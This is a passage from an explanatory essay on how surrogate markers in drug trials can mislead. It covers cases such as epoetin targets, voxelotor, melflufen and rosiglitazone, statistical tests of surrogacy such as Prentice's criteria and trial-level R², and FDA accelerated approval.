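But the trials don't establish it. Patients in CHOIR's high-target group reached an average of only 12.6 g/dL and needed 11,215 units of epoetin a week, compared with 6,276 units in the other group. So they differed from the other group in both haemoglobin level and drug dose. If large doses of epoetin harm blood vessels directly, for example, then the harm is a side effect of the drug, as with torcetrapib, rather than a result of higher haemoglobin. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to bring patients to the same haemoglobin level with different doses, which neither trial did.

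Another difficulty with the idea that doctors pushed haemoglobin outside its safe range is that the earlier studies included patients with levels above 12 g/dL, and they were doing well. Many of them presumably had high haemoglobin because their kidneys and bone marrow still worked fairly well, or because they responded easily to a small dose. These differences confounded the comparison at 12.5 g/dL and may well have confounded it at 10. Nobody had yet looked carefully at patients whom doctors had pushed to those levels with a drug.

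### Voxelotor: the same marker with a different meaning

In sickle cell disease, an inherited fault makes haemoglobin molecules stick together in long fibres after they release their oxygen. The fibres bend red cells into stiff crescents, which block small blood vessels and break apart early. Blocked vessels cause attacks of severe pain called vaso-occlusive crises, and the loss of cells causes anaemia. The drug voxelotor attaches to haemoglobin and stabilises it in its oxygen-carrying state. Haemoglobin in this state doesn't form fibres, so red cells should last longer.

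Voxelotor worked by the measure its developers chose, a rise in haemoglobin of more than 1.0 g/dL by week 24. In the HOPE trial, investigators randomly assigned 274 people to 1,500 mg of voxelotor a day, 900 mg a day or a placebo. Haemoglobin rose by that much in 51% of those on the higher dose, compared with 7% on placebo. Other blood tests showed that fewer red cells were breaking apart, and the share of patients whose side effects appeared or worsened during treatment was similar in all groups. The FDA gave voxelotor accelerated approval in 2019 based on these results. This legal route allows a drug to be sold on the evidence of a surrogate while its maker gathers proof of benefit.

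A gram of haemoglobin works differently with voxelotor attached. Haemoglobin is useful because it picks up oxygen in the lungs and releases it in the tissues, and voxelotor makes it hold the oxygen more tightly. Vives-Corrons (2026), in *Red Blood Cells Beyond Oxygen Transport*, notes that this may offset the gain in oxygen delivery from having more haemoglobin.

A textbook formula shows how. The oxygen that a decilitre of blood gives up on one trip round the body, in millilitres, is

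$$1.34 \times \text{Hb} \times (S_{\text{out}} - S_{\text{back}})$$

where Hb is the haemoglobin level in g/dL, 1.34 ml is the oxygen that one gram can carry, and the two *S* terms are the fractions of haemoglobin loaded with oxygen when blood leaves the lungs and when it comes back. Suppose a patient has 8 g/dL, and 30% of it unloads on each trip. Each decilitre delivers 3.2 ml. Now suppose a drug raises haemoglobin to 9.2, but only 24% of it unloads. The patient counts as a responder under HOPE's definition, and each decilitre delivers just under 3.0 ml, about 8% *less* than before.

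Those percentages are invented, and real patients are more complicated. The heart can pump harder to compensate, and if fewer cells sickle, blood may reach places it didn't reach before. Still, researchers in another field are interested in compounds related to voxelotor because they limit the release of oxygen. *A second-generation “hypoxia in a pill” rescues neurodegenerative phenotypes* describes experiments in which researchers gave mice a follow-up compound to voxelotor to keep oxygen from reaching tissue. They warn that such a treatment may prove unsuitable for people with sickle cell disease.

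In September 2024, the FDA (2024) announced that Pfizer was withdrawing voxelotor, sold as Oxbryta, because patients taking it in later trials had more deaths and more pain crises than patients on placebo. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) suspended the drug the same month. EMA's *Oxbryta* describes the two trials behind the decision. In one, which enrolled children at higher risk of stroke, eight died on voxelotor and two on placebo. The other tested the drug in people with leg ulcers, a common complication of sickle cell disease. One patient on voxelotor and none on placebo died in the first 12 weeks, and eight more died in the next 12, when everyone took voxelotor. According to *Drug development for sickle cell disease*, 88 patients were in that second phase, so about one in eleven died during it.

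The trial in children was not designed to detect deaths. Its planned enrolment was about 224 children aged 2 to 14, according to Veeva, and its main measure was the speed of blood flow in the brain's arteries, which doctors use to judge the risk of stroke. The drug had been approved on one surrogate, this follow-up study used another as its main measure, and the warning came from the safety data.

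The evidence that voxelotor caused these deaths is inconclusive. If the drug made no difference, and each of the ten deaths in the children's trial was equally likely to fall in either group, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still happen about 11% of the time. The later phase of the leg-ulcer trial had no placebo group. Early data from two patient registries suggested that pain attacks became more frequent after people started the drug, but the final analysis did not confirm this. But both trials also found more attacks of severe pain on voxelotor than on placebo, which HOPE had not, and this strengthens the case.

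Diamantidis, Argyrakouli and colleagues (2026), in *Anemia in a Cohort of Greek Patients with Sickle Cell Disease*, report that a high number of the deaths occurred at trial sites where malaria is endemic. Brousse, Rees and Colombatti (2025), in *What's wrong with drug development for sickle cell disease?*, point out that more than 95% of children with sickle cell disease in Europe survive to adulthood, compared with half or fewer in some African countries, and that a drug's effects could differ as much. Malaria alone can't explain the eight-to-two split in deaths, because children on placebo lived in the same places. But it could help explain the split if voxelotor made an infection harder to survive, and the drug might then be less dangerous where there is no malaria.

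EMA's committee looked for patients like that but found no group in which the benefits outweighed the risks, and it concluded that the mechanism behind the deaths and complications remained unclear. In October 2025 it recommended keeping the suspension, and the European Commission made the decision binding that December. This was reasonable even with the cause unsettled, because the case for voxelotor rested on a blood test. No trial had shown that patients had less pain or lived longer, so it didn't take much evidence of harm to outweigh the expected benefit.

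Etavopivat, a newer drug that helps red cells produce energy, raised haemoglobin about as often as voxelotor but seems to have had the opposite effect on patients' health. In a recent trial that Diamantidis and colleagues describe, 48.7% of patients on etavopivat had a haemoglobin response, close to voxelotor's 51%. Patients on etavopivat went a median of 38.4 weeks before their first pain crisis, compared with 20.9 weeks on placebo.

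Tighter oxygen binding probably doesn't explain by itself what happened with voxelotor, because etavopivat also makes haemoglobin bind oxygen more tightly. Etavopivat does this differently, by lowering the level of 2,3-BPG, a molecule that normally loosens the binding. The difference between the two drugs may depend on how much they tighten it, or it may have another cause.

### Melphalan flufenamide: a measure that stops too early

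Cancer trials often report *progression-free survival*, the time until a patient's cancer grows by a set amount or the patient dies. It is quicker to measure than overall survival and closer to what patients care about than a cholesterol level. But it leaves out anything the treatment does to the patient after the cancer has grown by that amount.

Melphalan flufenamide, or melflufen, is a chemotherapy drug for multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. The OCEAN trial compared it with an established drug, pomalidomide, in 495 patients whose myeloma had come back after several treatments. Both groups also took a steroid. Median progression-free survival was 6.8 months on melflufen and 4.9 on pomalidomide (hazard ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.98), but median overall survival was 19.8 months on melflufen and 25.0 on pomalidomide.

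Medians don't add up exactly, but a rough subtraction shows that patients on melflufen gained about two months before their cancer grew and lost about seven afterwards. One likely reason is that melflufen badly depletes blood cells, which can leave patients in worse condition for their next treatment. Pomalidomide may also have benefits that continue after the cancer grows. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming observe in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that outcomes such as survival often reflect many factors at once. Such outcomes therefore also reflect harms that a narrower measure misses.

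The survival difference might be due to chance. The hazard ratio for death was 1.10, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.44, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest benefit to a substantial harm. OCEAN also compared melflufen with another effective drug, so patients on melflufen may still have lived longer than they would have with no treatment.

American and European regulators reached different decisions from the same results. The FDA gave melflufen accelerated approval in February 2021, warned about the survival figures that July, and withdrew the approval in 2024. European regulators noticed that the shorter survival was concentrated in patients who had previously had a transplant of their own stem cells. Among those who had not, survival on melflufen was, if anything, longer. In 2022 they approved the drug for patients who had never had a transplant or whose cancer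 had not returned for at least three years after one. The difference between the groups is somewhat plausible biologically, because transplant patients have already received a high dose of a closely related drug, but subgroup findings are often wrong. Either way, the longer progression-free survival in the trial as a whole was a poor guide to who would live longer.

### Rosiglitazone: a disputed case

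Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, often appears next to CAST in lists of surrogate failures, though the evidence against it is weaker. Regulators approved it in 1999 and 2000 because it lowered blood glucose and glycosylated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over about three months. Patients and doctors hoped it would also prevent heart disease, the main cause of death in people with type 2 diabetes.

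In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack on rosiglitazone. Most of those trials were short and recorded few heart attacks, so a few more or fewer could have changed the result. The RECORD trial, which was designed to measure effects on the heart, followed 4,447 patients for about six years. According to Ciani and colleagues' summary of RECORD and the pooled analyses, adding rosiglitazone to standard treatment did not reduce cardiovascular risk, more patients went to hospital with heart failure, and there was a *potential* increase in heart attacks.

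Europe took the drug off the market in 2010, as *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* mentions. The United States kept it but restricted who could take it. Critics had questioned how RECORD's investigators classified deaths and heart attacks, particularly because everyone in the trial knew who was taking which drug, so the FDA required an independent review. A team at Duke University re-examined the patient records and reached much the same results as the original investigators. The FDA then lifted most of its restrictions in 2013.

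In 2020 a group led by Joshua Wallach analysed individual patient records from 33 rosiglitazone trials with 21,156 patients, which gave more complete counts of heart attacks than the published summaries. Patients taking the drug had 33% higher odds of a combined outcome that included heart attack, heart failure and death. Heart failure accounted for most of the increase. For heart attacks alone the increase was 17%, with a confidence interval from an 8% decrease to a 51% increase.

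Heart failure is the best-established harm of rosiglitazone. The drug makes the body retain fluid, which strains a weak heart through a mechanism unrelated to glucose. It is still unclear whether the drug also causes heart attacks, so saying that it lowered glucose and caused heart attacks goes beyond the data. It is safer to conclude that years of lower glucose on this drug did not visibly protect the heart. Glucose may still be a good surrogate for other outcomes, such as damage to the eyes and kidneys.

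### Causal and extremal Goodhart

These cases overlap with two of Manheim and Garrabrant's forms of Goodhart's law. In the *causal* form, someone intervenes to improve a measure, and the intervention changes how the measure relates to the goal. The crudest version is what they call metric manipulation. If a teacher alters students' grades, the grades go up without the students learning anything. If HDL cholesterol is only a sign of healthy arteries, then torcetrapib similarly raised patients' HDL readings without making their arteries healthier.

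Voxelotor is a subtler example. Haemoglobin was a fair guide to how much oxygen a patient's blood could deliver until doctors gave a drug that altered haemoglobin itself. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a similar failure, in which a planner uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but builds so many that they slow the wind and make the model inaccurate.

In the *extremal* form, a measure reaches unusually high or low values, where its usual relationship with the goal may no longer hold. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for this. People may have fitted too simple a rule to the ordinary cases, such as a straight line when the true relationship is curved. Or the situation may change past some threshold. For example, when wind exceeds the maximum a gauge can measure, the same reading goes with much more damage. The kidney trials look like a clear example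 of the extremal form, with haemoglobin beneficial up to about 11 or 12 g/dL and harmful above that.

By their definitions, though, CHOIR isn't an extremal case, because they reserve that form for selection, which means picking out cases that already score high. A doctor who selected kidney patients with naturally high haemoglobin would have found people who were doing well. The doctors in CHOIR injected a drug, which is an intervention, so the trial falls under the causal form even if the harm came from raising haemoglobin too far. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, describes the extremal form more loosely, as optimisation pushing you out of the range where the correlation exists, which fits drug dosing better.

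The remedy depends on what went wrong. If too much haemoglobin caused the strokes, doctors can aim for a lower level and keep most of the benefit. If the hormone itself was toxic at high doses, they should limit the dose, whatever the haemoglobin reading. With torcetrapib, no HDL target would have helped, because HDL was probably not worth raising.

Both forms of Goodhart's law describe how a measure stops tracking a goal, which explains why patients failed to benefit but not the worst of the harm. Torcetrapib's effect on the adrenal glands and rosiglitazone's on fluid balance would have hurt people even if nobody had measured their cholesterol or glucose. But relying on the marker can let a drug with such effects reach patients before anyone has counted the deaths.

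## What would prove that a surrogate can be trusted?

Statisticians test surrogates in two main ways. They can check within one trial whether the surrogate accounts for the drug's entire effect on the final outcome, or they can compare many trials to see whether the drugs that improved the surrogate more also helped patients more. Both methods need trials that recorded the final outcome, so the practical question is when the next trial can skip measuring it.

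### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a surrogate. Testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid way to test whether the treatment affects the final outcome. This means that any treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, or neither.

Checking this directly would take many trials, and some of them would give the wrong answer by chance, as Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) point out in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. Statisticians therefore use four conditions, known as Prentice's criteria, that they can examine in a single trial. In these criteria, *Z* is the treatment a patient gets, *S* is the surrogate, *T* is the final outcome, and *f*(*T* | *S*) is the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given surrogate value.

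- The treatment changes the surrogate: $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$
- The treatment changes the final outcome: $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$
- The surrogate predicts the final outcome: $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$
- Once you know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment they had tells you nothing more about their outcome: $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$

The last condition is the hardest to meet, and it is what people usually mean by "the Prentice criterion". If it holds, the surrogate captures the drug's entire effect on the outcome.

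Here is an invented drug that fails it. Without treatment, 60% of patients have an arrhythmia. Of those, 10% die, compared with 2% of the rest. The drug cuts the share with the arrhythmia to 10% but raises everyone's risk of death by five percentage points.

| | Untreated | On the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the arrhythmia | 60% | 10% |
| Deaths among patients with it | 10% | 15% |
| Deaths among patients without it | 2% | 7% |
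| Deaths overall | 6.8% | 7.8% |

Someone who knew the untreated death rates and the drug's effect on the arrhythmia would expect 2.8% of treated patients to die (10% of the 10% who still have the arrhythmia, plus 2% of the other 90%). That would be four fewer deaths per 100 patients than without the drug, but there is actually one more.

The drug changes both the arrhythmia and the death rate, and the arrhythmia predicts death, so the arrhythmia meets the three easier conditions. It fails the Prentice criterion because treated patients die more often than untreated patients with the same level of arrhythmia.

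The criterion can reveal a harm before a trial has enough deaths overall to show it. By the sample-size formula for comparing two arms, distinguishing overall death rates of 7.8% and 6.8% requires about 10,600 people per arm. Distinguishing death rates of 7% and 2% among patients without the arrhythmia requires only about 270 such patients per arm, and a trial with 670 people per arm would include that many.

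Passing the test means much less than failing it. A trial that finds no significant difference between treated and untreated patients with the same marker may simply be too small. To get around this, Laurence Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1992 to estimate how much of the drug's effect the surrogate explains:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{effect on outcome at a given value of the surrogate}}{\text{total effect on outcome}}$$

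A perfect surrogate would score 1, or 100%, but the invented drug scores 1 − 5/1, or minus 400%, so the score isn't really a proportion. In two real ovarian cancer trials that Buyse and colleagues analysed, the time until the cancer progressed "explained" 134% of the effect on survival, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 195%. Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers*, add that the estimate is very imprecise unless the drug's effect on the outcome is overwhelming, and most trials stop before the evidence gets that strong.

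The ovarian cancer trials also failed one of the easier conditions, because the treatment effect on survival was not statistically significant (P = 0.079). Buyse and colleagues expect this condition to fail often, since people most want a surrogate when they have no convincing effect on the outcome.

The criterion also relies on a comparison that is not randomised. Randomisation makes the two arms alike at the start, but treated patients without the arrhythmia may still differ from untreated patients without it, because the treated group includes many people whose arrhythmia the drug suppressed. If those people have weaker hearts, more of them will die, and a harmless drug will look toxic. Differences like this can also hide a real harm. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that a marker can meet the criterion even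 if there is no causal link between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome.

A trial that shows a surrogate meets the criterion has already measured what its drug does to patients. The next drug may affect patients in a way that bypasses the surrogate, even though the first drug did not.

### Three ways to get the surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. Their version is stricter than the one in the account of CAST because it requires a better surrogate to *cause* a better outcome, not just accompany it. They showed that the paradox can happen even then, and that neither the Prentice criterion nor two later definitions of a good surrogate prevent it.

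In 2013, Tyler VanderWeele traced the paradox to three sources. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of eye measurements as signs of brain disease, presents them as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate. Might the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might the surrogate and the outcome be correlated only because something else affects both? Might the treatment change the surrogate in some people, while the outcome depends on the surrogate in others?

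The invented arrhythmia drug has a **direct effect**, the harm that bypasses the surrogate.

**Confounding** occurs when something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) use a small model in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* to show how badly this can mislead. Suppose half of all patients are fit, and being fit adds 10 points to both a marker and a health score. The drug raises everyone's marker by one point and lowers everyone's health score by one point. If random variation with a standard deviation of one point is added to each measure, the correlation between marker and health is 0.94, yet the drug harms every patient. A larger fitness effect can bring the correlation as close to 1 as you like. Randomising patients to the drug doesn't solve this, because their marker values aren't randomised.

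The remaining source, **non-transitivity**, is harder to picture because the drug can do all its harm through the marker. This invented example has three kinds of patient.

| Share of patients | Marker without drug | Marker with drug | Survival without drug | Survival with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Bad | Good | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | Good | Bad | 90% | 50% |
| 30% | Bad | Bad | 50% | 50% |
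| Everyone | 20% good | 50% good | 73% | 65% |

The drug has no direct effect on survival, which changes only in patients whose marker changes. Patients with a good marker survive more often than those with a bad one, both without the drug (90% against 69%) and with it (80% against 50%). The drug also more than doubles the share of patients with a good marker. But overall survival falls by eight points, because the drug improves the marker in people whose survival doesn't depend on it and worsens it in people whose survival depends on it a great deal.

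A statistician who applied the Prentice criterion here would detect a problem, because among patients with a good marker, 90% survive without the drug and 80% with it. The drug isn't poisoning patients in a way the marker misses, although these figures make it look that way.

More trials of the drug would not correct the mistake. Suppose instead that the drug never worsened anyone's marker: 20% had a good marker with or without it, 30% improved and 50% stayed bad. Suppose also that the drug changed survival from 90% to 80% in the first group, from 67% to 80% in the second and from 70% to 50% in the third. The drug would then really be poisonous to people whose marker it leaves alone, but every figure a trial could record would be the same as before, because a trial observes each patient with the drug or without it, never both. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in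 surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, note that for reasons like this, most of the criteria in the literature can't be checked against data, even with unlimited randomised trials.

Non-transitivity is probably the least common of the three, because it requires a drug that moves the marker in opposite directions in different people, or one that doesn't move it in the people who would have benefited. CAST is unlikely to be an example of the version in the table, because every patient in its main comparison had already shown a large fall in extra beats on the drug. This points to a direct effect.

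Some statisticians have looked for conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers some that use only observed data, an improvement on conditions that nobody can test. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* has the more modest aim of measuring how likely the paradox is.

### Comparing many trials

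Another approach is to compare a drug's trial results with those of other drugs, rather than ask how it works on individual patients. One trial gives one estimate of the effect on the surrogate and one of the effect on the outcome. That proves little because, as Margueritte and colleagues observe, you can rescale almost any marker that the drug changes so that the two effects match. With 20 trials, you can plot each as a point and see whether the points fall near a line.

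Daniels and Hughes fitted such a line, allowing for the uncertainty in both measurements:

$$\text{effect on outcome} = a + b \times (\text{effect on surrogate}) + \text{scatter}$$

This is the earlier sum for a single drug, with its other effects, *e*, split into two parts. The intercept *a* is the part that the drugs share and the surrogate doesn't capture, and the scatter is the part that varies from drug to drug. For a good surrogate, *b* should be clearly different from zero, *a* should be close to zero, and the scatter should be small.

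They applied it to HIV trials, using the CD4 count as the surrogate and AIDS or death as the outcome. Thirteen of the 15 trials tested the older class of HIV drugs, which includes zidovudine, and compared treatments with each other or with placebo. In all eight comparisons where the new treatment raised the CD4 count by more than 30 cells relative to the alternative, the estimated rate of AIDS or death was lower. With gains of 10 to 30 cells, the rate was lower in five of eight comparisons. Where the CD4 count fell, the rate was lower in one of five.

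So CD4 gains are related to protection from AIDS and death, but only loosely. In one trial, patients on zidovudine plus didanosine gained 71 more CD4 cells than patients on zidovudine alone, and their rate of AIDS or death was 37% lower. Patients on didanosine alone gained 41 more cells than the zidovudine group, and their rate was 39% lower. These estimates have wide margins of error, but the larger rise in CD4 brought no visible extra protection.

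Buyse and colleagues extended the method to individual patients' records, which let them separate two properties that people often confuse. A surrogate has *individual-level surrogacy* if, within a trial, a patient's result on the surrogate predicts that patient's final outcome. It has *trial-level surrogacy* if, across many trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome. Statisticians usually report each as an *R*², which runs from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction).

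Researchers estimate the individual-level and trial-level *R*² in two stages. First, they estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome within each trial. The correlation that remains between patients' surrogates and outcomes, after adjusting for trial and treatment, gives the individual-level *R*². Then they plot each trial's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate and fit a line. The trial-level *R*² measures how well that line fits.

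A measure can predict which patients will do better without predicting which treatments will work better. Some patients with breast cancer have drug treatment before surgery, and sometimes the surgeon then finds no cancer left in the tissue. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no cancer left had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the rest (hazard ratio 0.44). But the trial-level *R*² was only 0.03, meaning that treatments that cleared the cancer in more patients did not predictably do more to prevent relapse.

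| Surrogate and final outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level *R*² (95% confidence interval) | The same as a correlation, *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer found at surgery, for event-free survival in breast cancer | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) | 0.17 (0 to 0.50) |
| Disease-free survival, for overall survival in HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.00) |
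| Progression-free survival, for overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.00) |
| The same, later analysis | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) | 0.68 (0.49 to 0.82) |

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which gathers these *R*² figures, offers several explanations for the first row. Patients with less dangerous tumours may respond better and also live longer, whatever drug they get. Doctors also act on what the surgeon finds. If they give stronger treatment to patients who still have cancer, a drug that clears fewer tumours may have equally good long-term results. This later treatment can destroy trial-level surrogacy even for a marker that lies on the path from the original treatment to survival.

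Critics of the breast cancer analysis fairly object that it included only 12 trials, compared very different treatments, and pooled several types of tumour. Trial-level *R*² can also be low when the treatments all have similar effects, because there is then little variation to predict. But the strong result for individual patients can't substitute for trial-level evidence, because it doesn't show whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome.

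When trial-level surrogacy holds, trials can be much shorter. In HER2-positive breast cancer, it took about 6 years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so trials that count relapses as well as deaths can report in about half the time. The analysis that produced the 0.85 left out one trial whose results did not fit, which makes that figure a little less impressive.

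The approach has an advantage over Prentice's because it is based on what happened to patients, so it counts side effects along with benefits and doesn't require the marker to cause anything. Suppose ten versions of the invented arrhythmia drug each suppressed the arrhythmia to a different degree but added the same five percentage points to the risk of death. Their results would fall on a line, with *a* equal to five extra deaths per 100 patients. The line would predict the next version's effect on deaths very well. It would also show that no version was worth taking, because even abolishing the arrhythmia would prevent only 4.8 deaths per 100.

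### How large an effect is large enough?

The line relating drugs' effects on the surrogate to their effects on the final outcome can be useful despite some scatter, if a drug's effect on the surrogate is big. The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate that allows a confident prediction of some benefit on the final outcome. Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse developed the idea in the mid-2000s, and Lassere and colleagues applied it to blood pressure and strokes.

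Suppose that across past trials each 1 mm Hg fall in blood pressure has gone with a 2.5% fall in strokes, and that the line passes through zero. Drugs with the same effect on pressure still differ, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If there were enough trials to fix the line exactly, the 95% prediction for a new drug would be 2.5% per mm Hg, give or take 9.8 points (1.96 times five). The prediction excludes zero once the fall reaches

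$$\text{threshold} = \frac{1.96 \times \text{scatter}}{b} = \frac{9.8}{2.5} \approx 3.9 \text{ mm Hg}$$

With fewer trials, the line is less certain, which raises the threshold. It may be higher than any drug can reach, or there may be no threshold at all, as Lassere and colleagues found for blood pressure and deaths from any cause. A drug that passes the threshold probably does some good, but it may not do enough to justify its cost or side effects.

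Germany's IQWiG, which assesses whether new treatments benefit patients, combined these ideas into a set of rules. Under its *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), a surrogate is valid if the correlation between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome is at least 0.85, judged by the lower end of the confidence interval, and invalid if the correlation is 0.7 or less. In between, validity is "unclear", and IQWiG uses the threshold effect to decide. If the whole 95% confidence interval for the new drug's effect on the surrogate lies above the threshold, IQWiG may accept this as proof of a benefit. If only the narrower 80% interval does, it may accept this as an "indication" of one.

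In the blood pressure example, a trial that found a fall of 6 mm Hg with a 95% interval from 3 to 9 would not count as proof, because the lower end of that interval is below 3.9. The 80% interval runs from just over 4 to just under 8, so the trial could count as an indication.

These grades assume that the validation study is highly reliable, and IQWiG lowers them if it isn't. When IQWiG reviewed 15 publications on colon cancer and six on breast cancer, none consistently met recognised quality standards. IQWiG also acknowledges that no cut-off for the correlation is generally accepted, so 0.85 and 0.7 are conventions, though sensible ones.

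If correlation were the only test, progression-free survival in colorectal cancer would have passed easily in the earlier analysis in the table, where the interval starts at 0.94. In the later analysis it would have failed or been unclear, depending on how much weight the interval is given. Disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer would be "unclear" despite a correlation of 0.92, because its interval starts at 0.82.

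Narrowing such intervals takes many trials, because each trial counts as a single point on the graph however many patients it enrols. By Fisher's textbook approximation, it takes about 15 trials for the lower end of the interval to reach 0.85 if the observed correlation is 0.95, and about 86 if it is 0.90. With five trials, the observed correlation would have to be 0.99.

Buyse and colleagues had data on 1,194 ovarian cancer patients, but from only four trials, too few to fit the model. They therefore treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a small trial, which gave them 50 data points. This was reasonable, but hospitals that run the same protocol with the same drugs provide less varied evidence than 50 separate trials would.

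In *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, Buch and Schönstein (2025) simulated how often a good surrogate would pass IQWiG's rules. With five trials of 1,000 patients each, and treatments that cut the rates of both progression and death by 30%, the threshold method validated the surrogate about 40% of the time, or 60% with a less cautious calculation. The correlation method validated it less often. Both researchers work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, and they suggest that a more lenient approach might help.

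They are right that five trials will rarely be enough. But they set the true correlation at 0.85, exactly IQWiG's cut-off, and a test that requires confidence that the correlation is at least 0.85 should fail nearly every time when the true value is 0.85. One alternative they mention, judging by the best estimate instead of the cautious end of the prediction interval, would let more surrogates through without making us any more certain about them.

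### A new class of drug

However many trials there are, they have all tested existing drugs. Predicting a new drug's effect on patients from its effect on the surrogate assumes that the two are related as they were for earlier drugs, and that any side effects don't harm patients by more than the variation in outcomes among those drugs. Trials of ten arrhythmia drugs with the same toxicity would let us predict the effect of an eleventh like them, but not of a drug that suppressed the arrhythmia some other way.

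Ellenberg was less worried about this for tumour shrinkage, because any cancer drug has to stop the tumour growing, than for laboratory markers further from the disease. The colorectal figures suggest that even measures of tumour growth can lose their value. The earlier analysis dates from when fluorouracil-based drugs were the only ones available to patients whose cancer had progressed. As treatment improved, patients had more options after progression, so survival depended more on what happened then, and the trial-level *R*² fell from 0.98 to 0.46.

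Statisticians disagree about how to choose the trials. IQWiG wants validation studies to stick to a narrow range of diseases and treatments. Buyse and colleagues see some variety as a strength, because there is more reason to expect a relationship to hold in the next trial if it has already held across different patients, designs and treatments. Both positions are reasonable, but a narrow range leaves few trials to compare, and a broad one may mix relationships that have little in common.

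A surrogate may also work in one group of patients and fail in another. Li and Wei (2026), in *SurroPilot*, argue that most validation methods ignore this and treat a surrogate as equally good for everyone. They describe software that searches a trial's data for such subgroups, using a language model to prepare the analysis and standard statistical methods to carry it out. It could be a useful check, though its findings need the same caution as other subgroup results.

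### Surrogate regret

All these methods ask how well the surrogate predicts the size or direction of an effect. In December 2025, Xu and colleagues proposed asking instead how much patients lose if doctors choose treatments by the surrogate. They call this *surrogate regret*:

$$\text{regret} = E[T(\pi_T)] - E[T(\pi_S)]$$

Here π*_T* is the rule that makes the best choice for each kind of patient as judged by the final outcome, π*_S* is the same rule as judged by the surrogate, and *E*[*T*(π)] is the average final outcome if doctors follow rule π. For the invented arrhythmia drug, π*_S* treats everyone and π*_T* treats no one, so the regret is one extra death per 100 patients.

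Regret depends on what doctors can tell about their patients in advance. In the non-transitive example, doctors who can't distinguish the three kinds of patient will give the drug to everyone, and the regret is eight points of survival. If a blood test could tell the three groups apart before treatment, doctors following the marker would treat only the half whose marker improves. The drug doesn't change those patients' survival, so the regret would be zero.

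A surrogate can predict health poorly and still lead to the right treatment decisions, as long as it correctly shows whether the drug helps or harms each kind of patient. That changes when there isn't enough of the drug for everyone. Suppose half of patients would gain 3 points of health and 3 points on the marker, and the other half would gain 1 point of health and 5 on the marker. Both measures correctly show that everyone benefits, so with enough of the drug, everyone should be treated. If there is only enough for half, doctors who go by the marker will choose the patients who gain 1 point of health, which is worse than choosing at random (an average gain of 2) or choosing by health (a gain of 3).

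Researchers can estimate regret only if the final outcome has been measured under the treatment in question, though Xu and colleagues' method allows the surrogate and the outcome to come from two different groups of people. They tried it on online advertising data, where the outcome was purchases or other responses and one of the surrogates was visits to the advertiser's site. Advertisers learn within weeks whether an ad worked. If a new drug's effect on survival will take ten years to appear, nobody can calculate the regret before then without assuming that the drug will behave like earlier ones.

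## When do drug regulators accept a surrogate, and how often has it misled them?

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug based on a surrogate in two ways. If strong evidence shows that the surrogate predicts a benefit to patients, the drug can get ordinary approval. If the surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict one, a drug for a serious condition can get *accelerated approval*, and its maker must then complete a *confirmatory trial* to find out whether patients benefit. About half of the accelerated approvals granted up to 2021 have become ordinary ones. The number of mistakes among the others is harder to determine, because a drug can be sold for years before anyone knows whether it helps.

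### Two standards of proof

The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for drug companies, sorts markers into three grades. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval, and one that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit can support accelerated approval. Other markers have too little evidence to support either, and the FDA notes that for many serious diseases these are the only markers available. Some well-known markers predict nothing useful. For example, you can't tell what a drug does to an infection from the fact that it lowers the patient's temperature.

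For accelerated approval, the law requires the same "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials as for any other drug. But the company only has to prove that the drug changes the marker, and can leave until later the question of whether that change helps patients. The route is open only to drugs that treat serious or life-threatening conditions and offer something that existing treatments don't.

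Officials use judgement to decide whether a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. They consider how well scientists understand the disease and the marker's role in it, and whether patients with better marker readings have better outcomes. They also consider whether other drugs that changed the marker helped patients, preferably drugs of the same class. The FDA finds this trial-level evidence the most persuasive, but admits that it is often missing, especially for rare diseases. It cites extra heartbeats and HDL cholesterol as markers whose correlation with patients' outcomes was misleading.

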